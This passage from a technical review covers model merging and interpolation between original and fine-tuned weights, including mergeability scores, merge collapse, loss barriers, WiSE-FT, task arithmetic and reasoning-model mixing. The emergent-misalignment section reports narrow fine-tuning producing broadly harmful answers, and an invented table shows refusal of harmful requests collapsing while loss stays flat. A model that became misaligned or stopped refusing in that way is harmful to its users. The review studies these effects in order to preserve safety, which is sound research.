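The same rate was best for merging two models trained on different sets of aerial images. The merged model kept 88.0% of the separate models' accuracy with TIES and 85.9% with task arithmetic, which adds scaled task vectors to the original weights. Models trained at 0.0001 merged badly with models trained at any other rate. Matching two models' learning rates is therefore a sensible precaution, though this experiment covers only one pair of similar tasks.

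### What the original model already knew

Some updates perform better after merging than others, even when the training recipe is the same. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) give each update a mergeability score in *Will it Merge?*. They repeatedly merge the update with random sets of other updates and record how well the merged models do on its own task. A score of 1 on a single question means every merged model answered it correctly.

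Llama-3.2-3B answered 1,931 factual questions, each with eight possible answers, and got 824 wrong. Training a separate LoRA model on the relevant Wikipedia page for each missed question produced 639 models that gave the right answer. The scores of these 639 updates were much more spread out around the average success rate than they would be if survival were pure chance, so some updates were consistently more likely to survive than others.

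The best predictor of whether a correction would survive was the gap between the probability the original model gave its chosen answer and the probability it gave the correct one. The smaller the gap, the more likely the correction was to survive. The size of the weight change was only weakly correlated with survival, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

Rahamim and colleagues found the same pattern in 81 LoRA models for Mistral-7B, each at least 99% accurate on its own task. Tasks on which the original model was accurate had higher scores. This is partly a result of how the score works. Merging dilutes each update and so moves the model back towards the original, which means accuracy can fall less on a task where the original is 80% accurate than on one where it is 10% accurate. The factual questions are better evidence because the original model got all of them wrong, but dilution may matter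 there too, since a diluted update can still close a small gap.

In this second collection, the updates with the lowest scores were also unusually large, with an average size of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the others. A very large update is therefore a warning sign, although size is a poor predictor of score among the rest.

Rahamim and colleagues tried giving more weight to updates for tasks on which the original model was weak. When they merged updates for two weak and two strong tasks, the merged model kept more of the gains from fine-tuning on the weak tasks and lost little or nothing on the strong ones. The adjustment is promising, but four tasks are too few to establish that it works.

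### Whether the tasks are compatible

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of several designs on eight standard language tasks, then merged the eight models of each design. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B before and after simple averaging.

| Task | Separate models | Average of all eight |
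|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| RTE, whether one sentence follows from another | 89.9% | 88.1% |
| CoLA, grammar | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| MNLI, as RTE with three answers | 90.8% | 86.1% |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 95.3% | 88.3% |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 88.0% | 74.0% |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 88.0% | 63.2% |
| WNLI, pronouns | 78.9% | 19.7% |

Most methods did badly on QQP and WNLI, and Cao and colleagues argue that collapse depends far more on the tasks than on the method. In their statistical tests, the effect of the task was highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), while the effect of the method was not significant (p = 0.575). The methods still differed on Llama-3.2-3B, where DARE lost 57% of the separate models' accuracy on average and the other four methods lost 17% to 22%.

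Some of the collapse may come from how the merged model chooses its answer rather than from lost knowledge. WNLI has two possible answers, so a score of 19.7% is much worse than guessing and suggests that the model often swaps them. On QQP, all five methods score exactly 63.2%, which is what a model would get by always answering "not a duplicate".

To find out what predicts failure, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B models and compared five measures with the loss of accuracy. Four measured conflict between the weights, such as how often two task vectors changed a weight in opposite directions. The fifth was the distance between the two models' last-layer outputs on the same inputs, five from each task. This distance predicted failure for every method except DARE, with p-values of 0.001 to 0.006. None of the weight measures reached significance for any method.

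With only 28 pairs, though, a correlation must reach about 0.37 to be significant. The best weight measure had a p-value of 0.085, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33, while the best results from last-layer distance were about 0.6. The evidence favours comparing outputs, but it does not show that weight conflicts are irrelevant.

Cao and colleagues also derive a limit on merging. Let Δ be the largest distance between the internal representations of any two of the models being merged. The merged model's representation must be at least Δ/2 from one of those two, because otherwise the two would be less than Δ apart. Its largest squared distance from the representations of the models being merged is therefore at least Δ²/4. This bound applies to every merging method and needs no assumption about the loss.

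Their upper bound is less well supported. They assume linear mode connectivity and infer that representations mix linearly when the weights do, but this doesn't follow from a flat loss. The theorem also assumes that every mix of the models has a low training loss, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse it is meant to explain. Finally, the theorem limits how far representations move rather than how much accuracy falls.

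A practical test gives better support. In one group of eight LoRA models, one task lost 70.8% of its accuracy when the models were merged with TIES, and the model for that task produced outputs unlike those of the other seven. Cao and colleagues formed two new groups by replacing that task with more compatible ones, and the worst losses were then 17.8% and 19.1%.

Rahamim and colleagues, by contrast, describe mergeability as a property of the update itself. They merged updates that had a perfect score with partners from every score range, and these updates survived about equally well each time. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A task whose outputs differ from those of every other task will fail with almost any partner, so its fragility will look like its own property. Rahamim and colleagues also varied the partners only for updates with perfect scores, which were the least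 likely to show an effect.

### Checks before averaging two models

The evidence supports a few inexpensive checks:

1. Confirm that both models started from the same pretrained weights. If fine-tuning added new modules, they need the same starting values too.
2. Measure the loss at several points on the line, separately for each task. A bump on a task that both models learned is a barrier. A steady fall on a task that only one of them learned is a trade-off.
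3. Run both models on a few inputs from each task and compare their last-layer outputs with those of pairs that merged well. An unusually large distance is a reason to expect interference.
4. Test the original model on each task. Where it was weak, expect the merged model to lose more of what fine-tuning added.
5. For simple averaging, try earlier checkpoints as well as the ones with the best validation loss.
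6. Build the average and test it against the tolerance for every behaviour that must survive, including refusal if that matters. The other checks can rule out a poor merge early, but none of them can replace this one.

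## What a low-loss path shows about how two models behave

Two models can get the same test score and still reach their answers in different ways, and the difference may show only on unusual inputs. If a straight low-loss path between two models proved that they work alike, looking for one would be a way to check an update with little compute. Most experiments on this question used image and text classifiers that could take a misleading shortcut. One experiment measured whether a language model refused harmful requests.

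### Text classifiers with different shortcuts

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared copies of BERT fine-tuned for three tasks: 100 for MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), 100 for QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) and 48 for CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). The models for each task differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, for MNLI and QQP, the starting weights of the final layer.

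MNLI models often use word overlap as a shortcut. Such a model would conclude from "the dog scared the cat" that "the dog was scared by the cat", because the sentences share their main words. HANS, a diagnostic set by McCoy and colleagues, contains sentence pairs on which this shortcut fails. Another part of HANS targets a syntactic shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies every clause inside it. ("If the dog barked, the cat ran" does not imply that the dog barked.)

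Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap between each pair of models, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. This measure includes a bump between two dips, which the ordinary barrier can miss. They then grouped models with small gaps between them. The grouping used only the loss on ordinary examples of the task, yet the clusters also differed on the diagnostic sets.

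| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS word-overlap pairs, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP questions with reordered words, F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, correlation with the right labels | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA sentences from new sources, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster behaved as if word order hardly mattered. Models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to syntax but also more prone to the syntactic shortcut. Neither group did well on the word-overlap test, where guessing would score 50%.

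The results for the other two tasks are weaker. The smaller CoLA cluster was a single model. Relative to the spread within the larger cluster, the QQP clusters differed more clearly on ordinary questions than on reordered ones, so word order may not be what separates them. Distance in weight space also predicted how well MNLI models did on HANS, and Juneja and colleagues leave open whether distance is the more basic cause.

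The clusters became more distinct during training. QQP models near the centre of a cluster moved closer to that centre, while some near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster. A model's shortcut may therefore be predictable before training ends. Training only the final layer before full fine-tuning removed most of the clustering on MNLI, presumably because every copy then began full fine-tuning from nearly the same weights.

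### Different features of the input

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) conjecture that if any two trained networks have no straight low-loss path between them, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, the networks rely on different features of the input.

Mechanistic similarity compares how two networks respond to interventions on their inputs. Each input comes from several independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, and an intervention changes one factor but not the others. A network is invariant to an intervention if its average loss does not rise. For example, a network that recognises birds by their shape is invariant to a change of background, but one that recognises them by the sky behind them is not. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. Despite its name,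 the definition does not compare what the networks compute internally, and it depends on which interventions the researchers choose.

Lubana and colleagues controlled which feature a network used by adding a 3 by 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, with the box's position indicating the class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box. The researchers then looked for paths between one of these networks and a network trained without boxes. On images with boxes, they found a curved low-loss path, but the straight line had a barrier even after neuron matching. Performance did not stay high along the curve when they moved the box or replaced the image behind it.

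They also fine-tuned box-trained networks on images without boxes. At a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original on images with boxes, and it still used the box to predict the class. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared and the network stopped using the box. A barrier also appeared at small learning rates if the box had perfectly predicted the class in the original training, because the network had then learned no other usable feature. Fine-tuning on clean data may therefore fail to stop a network from relying on an unwanted feature.

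### Creating a barrier on purpose

Most methods for safe updates try to avoid barriers. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, which Lubana and colleagues built on their conjecture, deliberately creates one between the new network θ and the original θ_C, which relies on the cue. It minimises the sum of three terms:

- **Clean loss:** the ordinary loss of θ on a small set of images without the cue.
- **Barrier term:** the average of |1 − L(γ(t))|, where γ(t) is a random point on the line from θ to θ_C and L is its loss on images with the cue. The target of 1 stops the method from raising the loss without limit.
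- **Invariance term:** the squared distance between the network's average internal features for images with and without the cue, averaged over the classes.

The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18 networks after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images. The cue appeared in 60% of their original training images. In CIFAR-100, the cue was the box's colour and position. The last column counts an answer as correct if it matches the cue rather than the picture, so a lower score is better.

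| Data and method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random picture, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, full method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10, no barrier term | 75.8% | 93.0% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning | 44.4% | 99.2% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100, full method | 42.7% | 65.0% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
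| CIFAR-100, no barrier term | 44.7% | 99.8% | 17.5% | 81.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the full method lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 points, and the box then had almost no effect on the network. Much of this robustness came from the invariance term, since the network already handled a random box fairly well without the barrier term. On CIFAR-100 the barrier term was essential. But when 90% of the original CIFAR-100 images had the cue, the final network still followed it on 46% of random pictures.

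A barrier alone did not guarantee that a network ignored the cue. In a third dataset, the cue was a picture of clothing joined to each CIFAR-10 image. Without the invariance term, accuracy was 74.2% with no cue but only 40.4% with a correct one. The network had learned to avoid the class that the clothing indicated, which creates a barrier but still relies on the cue.

### Does a barrier prove different behaviour?

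Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a loss barrier between them. Swapping the two neurons of the |x| network produces such a pair. Lubana and colleagues exclude such cases by allowing for symmetries, but Ainsworth and colleagues' two tiny networks also give identical outputs, and no reordering of their neurons removes the barrier. This example would contradict the conjecture if the conjecture were not limited to solutions that training finds.

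The conjecture is difficult to test on large trained networks because a barrier that remains after matching may mean that the networks use different features or that the method missed a better match. Kwok and colleagues changed a single weight at the start of training, which led to a barrier that reordering did not lower. If the conjecture holds and the matching was adequate, this change altered which features the network learned to use. Researchers could test this by comparing the networks on a list of interventions, but finding no difference would not refute the conjecture, since the networks might differ on a feature missing from the list.

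Barriers between models fine-tuned from the same network are more informative, because the models inherit the same neuron order. When Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons in their BERT models, the existing order was already the best match. Even so, RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size without clear clusters. A barrier is therefore a good reason to look for a difference in behaviour, but it doesn't prove one exists or show what it is.

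### Does a flat line prove the same behaviour?

Two networks can also behave differently on new inputs even when a low-loss path connects them. Consider a network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ stands for shape and x₂ for background, and both always equal the right answer y (either 1 or −1) in the training data. Network A has weights (1, 0) and uses only shape. Network B has weights (0, 1) and uses only background. A mix of the two has weights (1 − α, α) and outputs (1 − α)y + αy = y on the training data, so the training loss is zero along the whole line between A and B. But for a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, A outputs 1, B outputs −1, and the network with their average weights outputs 0.

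Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that networks with different mechanisms can be linearly connected. They suggest that this requires features of similar complexity, measured by how many pieces the boundary between the classes needs. For a simple network with one hidden layer, they prove that two solutions relying on features of different complexity cannot be linearly connected, however their neurons are ordered. They present this as support for their conjecture, but the proof goes in the opposite direction, from different features to a barrier. In that setting, a linear path with no barrier rules out a difference in feature complexity, though A and B show that it doesn't rule out other differences.

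Individual answers can also change while the average loss on the same test stays flat. The table shows an invented example with two yes-or-no test questions and a harmful request outside the test.

| α | Probability of right answer, question 1 | Probability of right answer, question 2 | Average loss | Probability of refusing the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
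| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The models at the two ends of the path have the same loss and accuracy, but each gets the question wrong that the other gets right. Refusal almost disappears, but the loss does not change.

A very low loss along a path limits how much the networks' answers can change. If a network's top answer is wrong, it gave the right answer a probability of at most ½, which adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss. So if the average loss on a test set never exceeds 0.01 along a line, no network on the line can get more than about 1.4% of the test set wrong, and any two can disagree on at most 2.9% of it. At an average loss of 0.5, the same calculation allows an error rate of 72%, which is too high for the limit to be useful. The limit applies only to inputs in the test set.

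Real classifiers fall between these extremes. Hepburn and colleagues measured how often two networks gave the same wrong answer on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-22, the rate was 19.7% for networks sampled from a flat line and 10.5% for networks from different random starts. The difference was smaller for networks with one hidden layer (24.5% against 18.5%). Connected networks therefore tend to behave alike. But the sample included mixed networks, which are bound to resemble their neighbours on the line, so the comparison probably overstates how similar two separately trained networks would be.

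Hepburn and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on satellite images taken at different wavelengths of light. The barriers between them were close to zero, but the mixed networks' average precision, a measure of how well a network ranks the right labels, fell by up to 15%. The drop was larger when the wavelengths were further apart.

Behaviour can change along a low-loss curved path too. Juneja and colleagues joined MNLI models from different clusters by a path with nearly constant loss on ordinary MNLI examples, but the loss on the word-overlap pairs rose to a peak along the same path.

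Anyone using a path to choose a safe update therefore has to measure the protected behaviour itself at the points they might use. Suppose an update must keep the error rate on MNLI below 17%. The average model in either BERT cluster meets this limit, with errors of 15.6% and 16.1%. But an update that moved a typical model from the larger cluster to the smaller one would cut its accuracy on the word-overlap pairs by about two thirds. If that ability matters, it needs its own score and tolerance, as does refusal of harmful requests.

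### Language models and emergent misalignment

The behaviour of large language models can also change gradually along a line of usable models. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues from linear mode connectivity that mixing the weights of an instruction-following model and a reasoning model should give working models if both come from the same base. *MI-Distillation* (2026) examined the written reasoning of such mixes for two models with about 3 billion weights each. Neighbouring mixes produced similar reasoning, but the reasoning shifted steadily along the line and was quite different at the two ends.

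Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broad bad behaviour, is a more worrying case. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice and hostile answers to unrelated questions. This may happen because the fine-tuning moves the model into a different minimum.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) tested moving the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in two directions, one given by the gradient for learning insecure code and the other by the gradient for learning secure code. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed stable for about the same distance in both directions. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the model became unsafe after a much shorter distance in the insecure direction. Along part of that path, the model therefore kept its MMLU score but became less likely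 to refuse harmful requests.

The paper goes too far in offering this as a geometric explanation of emergent misalignment. Its experiment followed a fixed gradient rather than the line to a fine-tuned model, and AdvBench measures responses to harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment appears in answers to harmless questions.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for minima with less misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate. They then looked for runs that had lower training loss than another run and were better aligned on unrelated questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they added evaluation data. They conclude that the runs may share one minimum or may have reached several that all produce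 misalignment.

Soligo and colleagues found that a model learns to be misaligned in general more easily than it learns to misbehave only in the domain it was trained on. Both solutions can fit the narrow training data, so researchers cannot distinguish them by training loss alone.

Emergent misalignment can be reversed, but this doesn't show whether a loss barrier separates the aligned and misaligned models. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. Once the lengths were similar, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. This makes it seem less likely that the model is trapped in a minimum, but further training can also carry a model over or around a barrier.

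As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad effect as an open question. It cites evidence that misalignment scores for identical answers can change substantially with the judge (usually another language model) or the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. A comparison along a path should therefore use the same judge and threshold at every point. It should also measure general ability separately, because a model that has merely become less capable can score as misaligned.

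## Choosing a point between the original and the fine-tuned model

A single fine-tuning run gives a range of possible updates, which lie on the straight line between the original model and the fine-tuned one. The fraction of the update applied is α, which runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). Choosing α means trading the new skill against whatever the update has to preserve. In the experiments below, that is mostly accuracy on other tasks or reasoning before answering, not refusal of harmful requests.

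### Why part of an update can bring most of the gain

Suppose loss on the old task rises as α² along the line, while the remaining loss on the new task falls as (1 − α)².

| α | Share of the full gain on the new task | Share of the full harm to the old task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Let α be the fraction of the way from the original model to the fine-tuned one, and let a and b be the harm and gain from moving all the way. If the harm is aα² and the gain still missing is b(1 − α)², moving halfway brings three quarters of the gain and one quarter of the harm. The total loss, aα² + b(1 − α)², is lowest at α = b/(a + b). When the full harm is three times the full gain, the best α is 0.25.

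This example assumes that both losses have constant curvature along the line. It also assumes that the original model minimises the old-task loss along the line, so the first steps do almost no harm, and that the fine-tuned model minimises the new-task loss, so the last steps bring almost no gain. If the old-task loss already slopes upward at the original model, harm begins immediately. If fine-tuning stopped early, the last steps may still be worth taking. As long as both losses are convex along the line, the midpoint has at least half the gain and at most half the harm of the fine-tuned model. These bounds are no longer guaranteed if there is a loss barrier along the line or if a behaviour switches on or off abruptly.

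A mixture of the two models can also do better than either one on a single test. Fine-tuning minimises loss on its training examples, but test loss may be lowest slightly before the fine-tuned model on the line. For example, if test loss is (α − 0.8)², it is 0.64 at the original model (α = 0), 0.04 at the fine-tuned model (α = 1) and zero at α = 0.8.

### Finding the largest acceptable α

The usual procedure is short, and it also works for an edit to a single layer:

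1. Fine-tune the model and keep a copy of the original.
2. Choose the behaviour to protect, a score for it and a tolerance.
3. Build mixtures at several values of α, and measure both the new task and the protected behaviour on held-out data.
4. Take the largest α that meets the tolerance, or a smaller acceptable one if it does better on the new task.
5. Test that model once more on fresh data, because the best of many candidates may have passed by luck.

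In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) apply this to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Human-written solutions rarely include such reasoning, so fine-tuning on them can teach a model to skip it. Feng et al. choose the largest α at which the model still reasons on every calibration example. A model that skips reasoning does so from the first token, so generating a few tokens per example is enough to check.

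The search repeatedly halves the range of α, because the share of answers with reasoning fell steadily as α rose. If a score dips and then recovers, the search can miss the largest acceptable α, but the value it returns has still passed the test.

The table shows some of their results. "Other tasks" is an average over maths, science and instruction-following tests.

| Model and new task | New task: original / fine-tuned / mixed | Other tasks: original / fine-tuned / mixed |
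|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B, summaries | 83.8 / 91.6 / 88.2 | 46.9 / 20.0 / 45.0 |
| OpenThinker 7B, Rust code | 56.9 / 57.3 / 60.7 | 45.4 / 32.9 / 46.0 |
| Qwen R1-D 7B, Rust code | 30.6 / 50.1 / 41.6 | 51.0 / 48.6 / 50.8 |
| Apriel 15B, Rust code | 62.8 / 63.6 / 66.5 | 56.9 / 56.5 / 59.4 |
| Olmo3 7B, summaries | 88.9 / 92.4 / 92.4 | 61.6 / 58.6 / 58.6 |

Fine-tuning OpenThinker on summaries more than halved its score on the other tasks, and mixing the fine-tuned model with the original recovered nearly all of the loss. For Qwen R1-D, mixing kept only a little over half of the gain in coding. Another method, which retrains the fine-tuned model to imitate the original on unrelated prompts, worked better than mixing for Qwen R1-D on both new tasks.

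Protecting one behaviour does not necessarily protect others. Olmo3 still reasoned on every example after fine-tuning, so the rule gave α = 1, but the model lost 3 points on the other tasks. The calibration result also did not fully carry over to new data. The OpenThinker mixture for Rust reasoned on every calibration example but on only 98.6% of the test problems, which came from a slightly different source.

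### WiSE-FT and model soups

The procedure goes back to WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They used CLIP, which can classify photographs without further training by comparing them with captions that name each class. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it better at ImageNet but worse at recognising the same kinds of object in sketches, sculptures and unusual scenes. They wanted to protect its accuracy on five such test sets.

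| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of the five other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Mixture at α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Mixture at the best α for each column | 87.1% | 77.4% |

The halfway model did better than both the original and the fine-tuned model in both columns. Its results are also a fairer guide than those in the last row, for which the researchers chose α using the test results. On ImageNet and each of the five other sets, accuracy at every α was at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the original and fine-tuned models' accuracies, so there was no barrier between them. The researchers recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will be used on.

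When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, mixing the weights gives exactly the same result as mixing the two models' outputs, because the output is linear in that layer's weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, while the original was more confident on most of the other datasets. The mixed output therefore tended to follow the more reliable model, which partly explains why the method works. When fine-tuning changes every layer, mixing weights is no longer equivalent to mixing outputs, and the method relies on there being no loss barrier on the line between the two models.

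In 2022, a group led by Wortsman introduced model soups, which average the weights of several fine-tuned models. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) describes the aim as better accuracy without extra computation when the model is used, since the result is still one network. A soup need not include the original model, so it can improve accuracy on the new task but leave in place any damage that all the fine-tuned models share. WiSE-FT, by contrast, moves back towards the original weights.

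### Averaging against the alignment tax

Training on human feedback aims to make a language model more helpful and less harmful, but it can weaken abilities the model already had. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured it on OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a second model scored them, and the first model trained on the highest-scoring ones. As its answers scored higher, its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while its common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

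Mixing the weights from before and after this training gave a better trade-off between reward and old abilities than nearly every alternative tested. The alternatives included stopping early, penalising distance from the original weights, LoRA and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. Replaying up to four times as much pretraining text as feedback data did worse than mixing on two of three benchmarks.

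Lin and colleagues then divided the 26 layers into three blocks and mixed one block at a time, keeping the other two as they were after feedback training. Mixing only the eight layers nearest the input raised the reward and also improved the old abilities. They suggest that these layers represent basic features, such as word meanings, which help with both. In their simplified mathematical model, averaging helps more when the tasks are similar and less when the two models already use the same features.

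Heterogeneous Model Averaging gives each block its own interpolation weight α. It fixes the average of these weights and searches for the combination with the highest reward. Three blocks worked better than six or nine. With more blocks, the reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, probably because the search overfitted to the reward.

The table shows the method applied to two published models with 7 billion weights each. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference model's.

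| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34% | 36.55 |
| After averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55% | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3% | 38.09 |
| After averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4% | 38.71 |

Every score rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points. The comparison does not include a mixture with one α for all layers, so it does not show how much the separate ratios added. Neither reward nor win rate measures refusal of harmful requests.

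Lin and colleagues recommend an average α of 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment. In their formula, α multiplies the feedback-trained weights, so 0.2 is only a fifth of the way from the original model to the fine-tuned one. The quadratic example would predict only 36% of the gain there. Anyone adopting this value should check which model's weights α multiplies in the code, and also test values along the rest of the line.

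### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends the idea to several fine-tuned models. With task vectors τ₁, τ₂ and so on, the new model is

θ = θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …

Each term moves the weights along the line from the original model θ₀ to one fine-tuned model. Two task vectors span a plane, and their coefficients determine a point in it. Mixing two fine-tuned models directly is the special case where the coefficients add up to 1.

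The method rests on a linear approximation. Let z(θ) be the network's outputs and J the matrix of their slopes with respect to the weights. For small changes,

z(θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ≈ z(θ₀) + α₁Jτ₁ + α₂Jτ₂.

In this approximation, the effects of the task vectors add up. The second vector can still interfere with the first task by changing the outputs on that task's inputs, unless Jτ₂ is close to zero on those inputs. If it is, each coefficient can be chosen separately.

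Another reason adding task vectors can work, according to Crisostomi, is that they behave approximately like gradients. If each model takes a single gradient step of size η from θ₀ on its whole dataset, its task vector is exactly −η times the gradient of its loss. Adding the task vectors then gives the same step as training on all the tasks together. After many steps this is no longer exact, because each model computes its later gradients at a different point.

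Some researchers make the approximation exact by fine-tuning a linearised version of the network, but this lowers accuracy. *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) reports that, across six image tasks, linearised models averaged 87.5% accuracy on the task each was fine-tuned on, compared with 93.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Forecasting interference before a merge

In the same study, Hidekel and Raviv tested whether a linear approximation can predict interference between ordinary fine-tuned models. If a fraction α of task B's vector, τ_B, is added to a model fine-tuned on task A, θ_A, the predicted change in the model's outputs on A's inputs is α times the slope of those outputs in the direction of τ_B. Computing this change takes one derivative calculation and some unlabelled examples, without building the merged model.

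They fine-tuned CLIP on six image tasks and compared the forecasts with the actual results. In the table, an agreement of 1 means the outputs changed in exactly the forecast direction, and 0 means the two directions were unrelated. The last column gives the average error in predicted accuracy.

| Merge | Where they computed the slope | Agreement | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One added task, α = 0.2 | Receiving model θ_A | 0.95 | 0.13 |
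| One added task, α = 0.4 | Receiving model θ_A | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| One added task, α = 0.2 | Original model θ₀ | 0.12 | – |
| Complete merge of all six | Receiving model θ_A | 0.67 to 0.79 | 3.5 to 11.8 |
| Complete merge of all six | Two points along the path | 0.96 to 0.99 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

In the first two rows, the forecast's errors were half the 0.26 and 0.60 points that would have resulted from predicting no change. At α = 0.2, the forecast also identified 82% of the examples on which the model's answer changed, and 79% of the examples it flagged were correct.

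The forecast from the original model was almost useless because of the direction of fine-tuning, not the distance. Slopes computed at points as far from θ_A as the original model is, but in a random direction, gave nearly as good a forecast as those at θ_A itself. Within about 20 steps of training on task A, the response to B's vector had typically turned by 45 degrees. This undermines explanations of task arithmetic that linearise the network at θ₀, at least for these image models. In a simple move from the original model towards one fine-tuned model, however, the original is the receiving model, so it is the right place to compute the slope for small α.

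Hidekel and Raviv use the forecast to adjust the coefficients of an existing merge. This raised the average accuracy of one six-task merge by 3.1 points, but the same adjustment based on slopes from the original model lowered it by 3.8.

In small language models tuned with LoRA, the forecast agreed well with changes in the outputs on fixed text, and slopes from the original model were somewhat more informative than in the image models. But the forecast did not identify which freely written answers would get worse. This is a serious gap for safety because those answers are where a model refuses or complies.

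### Between instruction and reasoning models

Many developers release one model that answers directly and another that reasons first, and mixing the two gives some control over how long the resulting model reasons. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, mixed the two versions of Qwen3-4B. In the table, α is the share of the reasoning model, and the second column gives the share of maths answers that contained the marker that ends the reasoning.

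| α | Marked reasoning | Maths accuracy | Tokens per maths answer | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.6% | 15,097 | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2% | 16,794 | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 55.8% | 12,448 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 62.5% | 11,189 | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0% | 12,681 | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 80.5% | 17,574 | 86.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 80.4% | 22,813 | 86.6% |

At α = 0.8 the mixture matched the reasoning model on maths with 23% fewer tokens. But marked reasoning appeared abruptly between α = 0.4 and 0.6, and the model became much worse at following instructions around the same point. Its instruction-following score at the midpoint was 16 points below the average of the two endpoint models, a clear barrier in this behaviour.

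Wu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to instructions that limit the length of the answer. One of their examples suggests another cause. At α = 0.4, the model ended its reasoning with the wrong marker, so a grader would treat the reasoning as part of the answer. Whatever the cause, a mixture of two acceptable models can be unacceptable.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* describes a smooth trade-off between accuracy and answer length for the same pair of models, but tested only maths. With an older pair, answers to one set of contest problems were longer at α = 0.7 than the reasoning model's answers. The paper also proposes choosing α separately for each question, using a small model trained to score the options. This method averaged 91.6% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, compared with 88.2% for the reasoning model, and used 71% as many tokens.

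The best ratio may also differ between parts of the network. When Wu and colleagues left the feed-forward layers at their instruction-model values, marked reasoning almost disappeared. Leaving the attention layers at theirs hardly affected marked reasoning but lowered maths accuracy by 9 points. *GRIP* (2026) learns a separate ratio for each module, using a reward for correct and short answers. *ThinkSwitch* trains the instruction model on a new skill, then transfers that skill to the reasoning model by interpolation.

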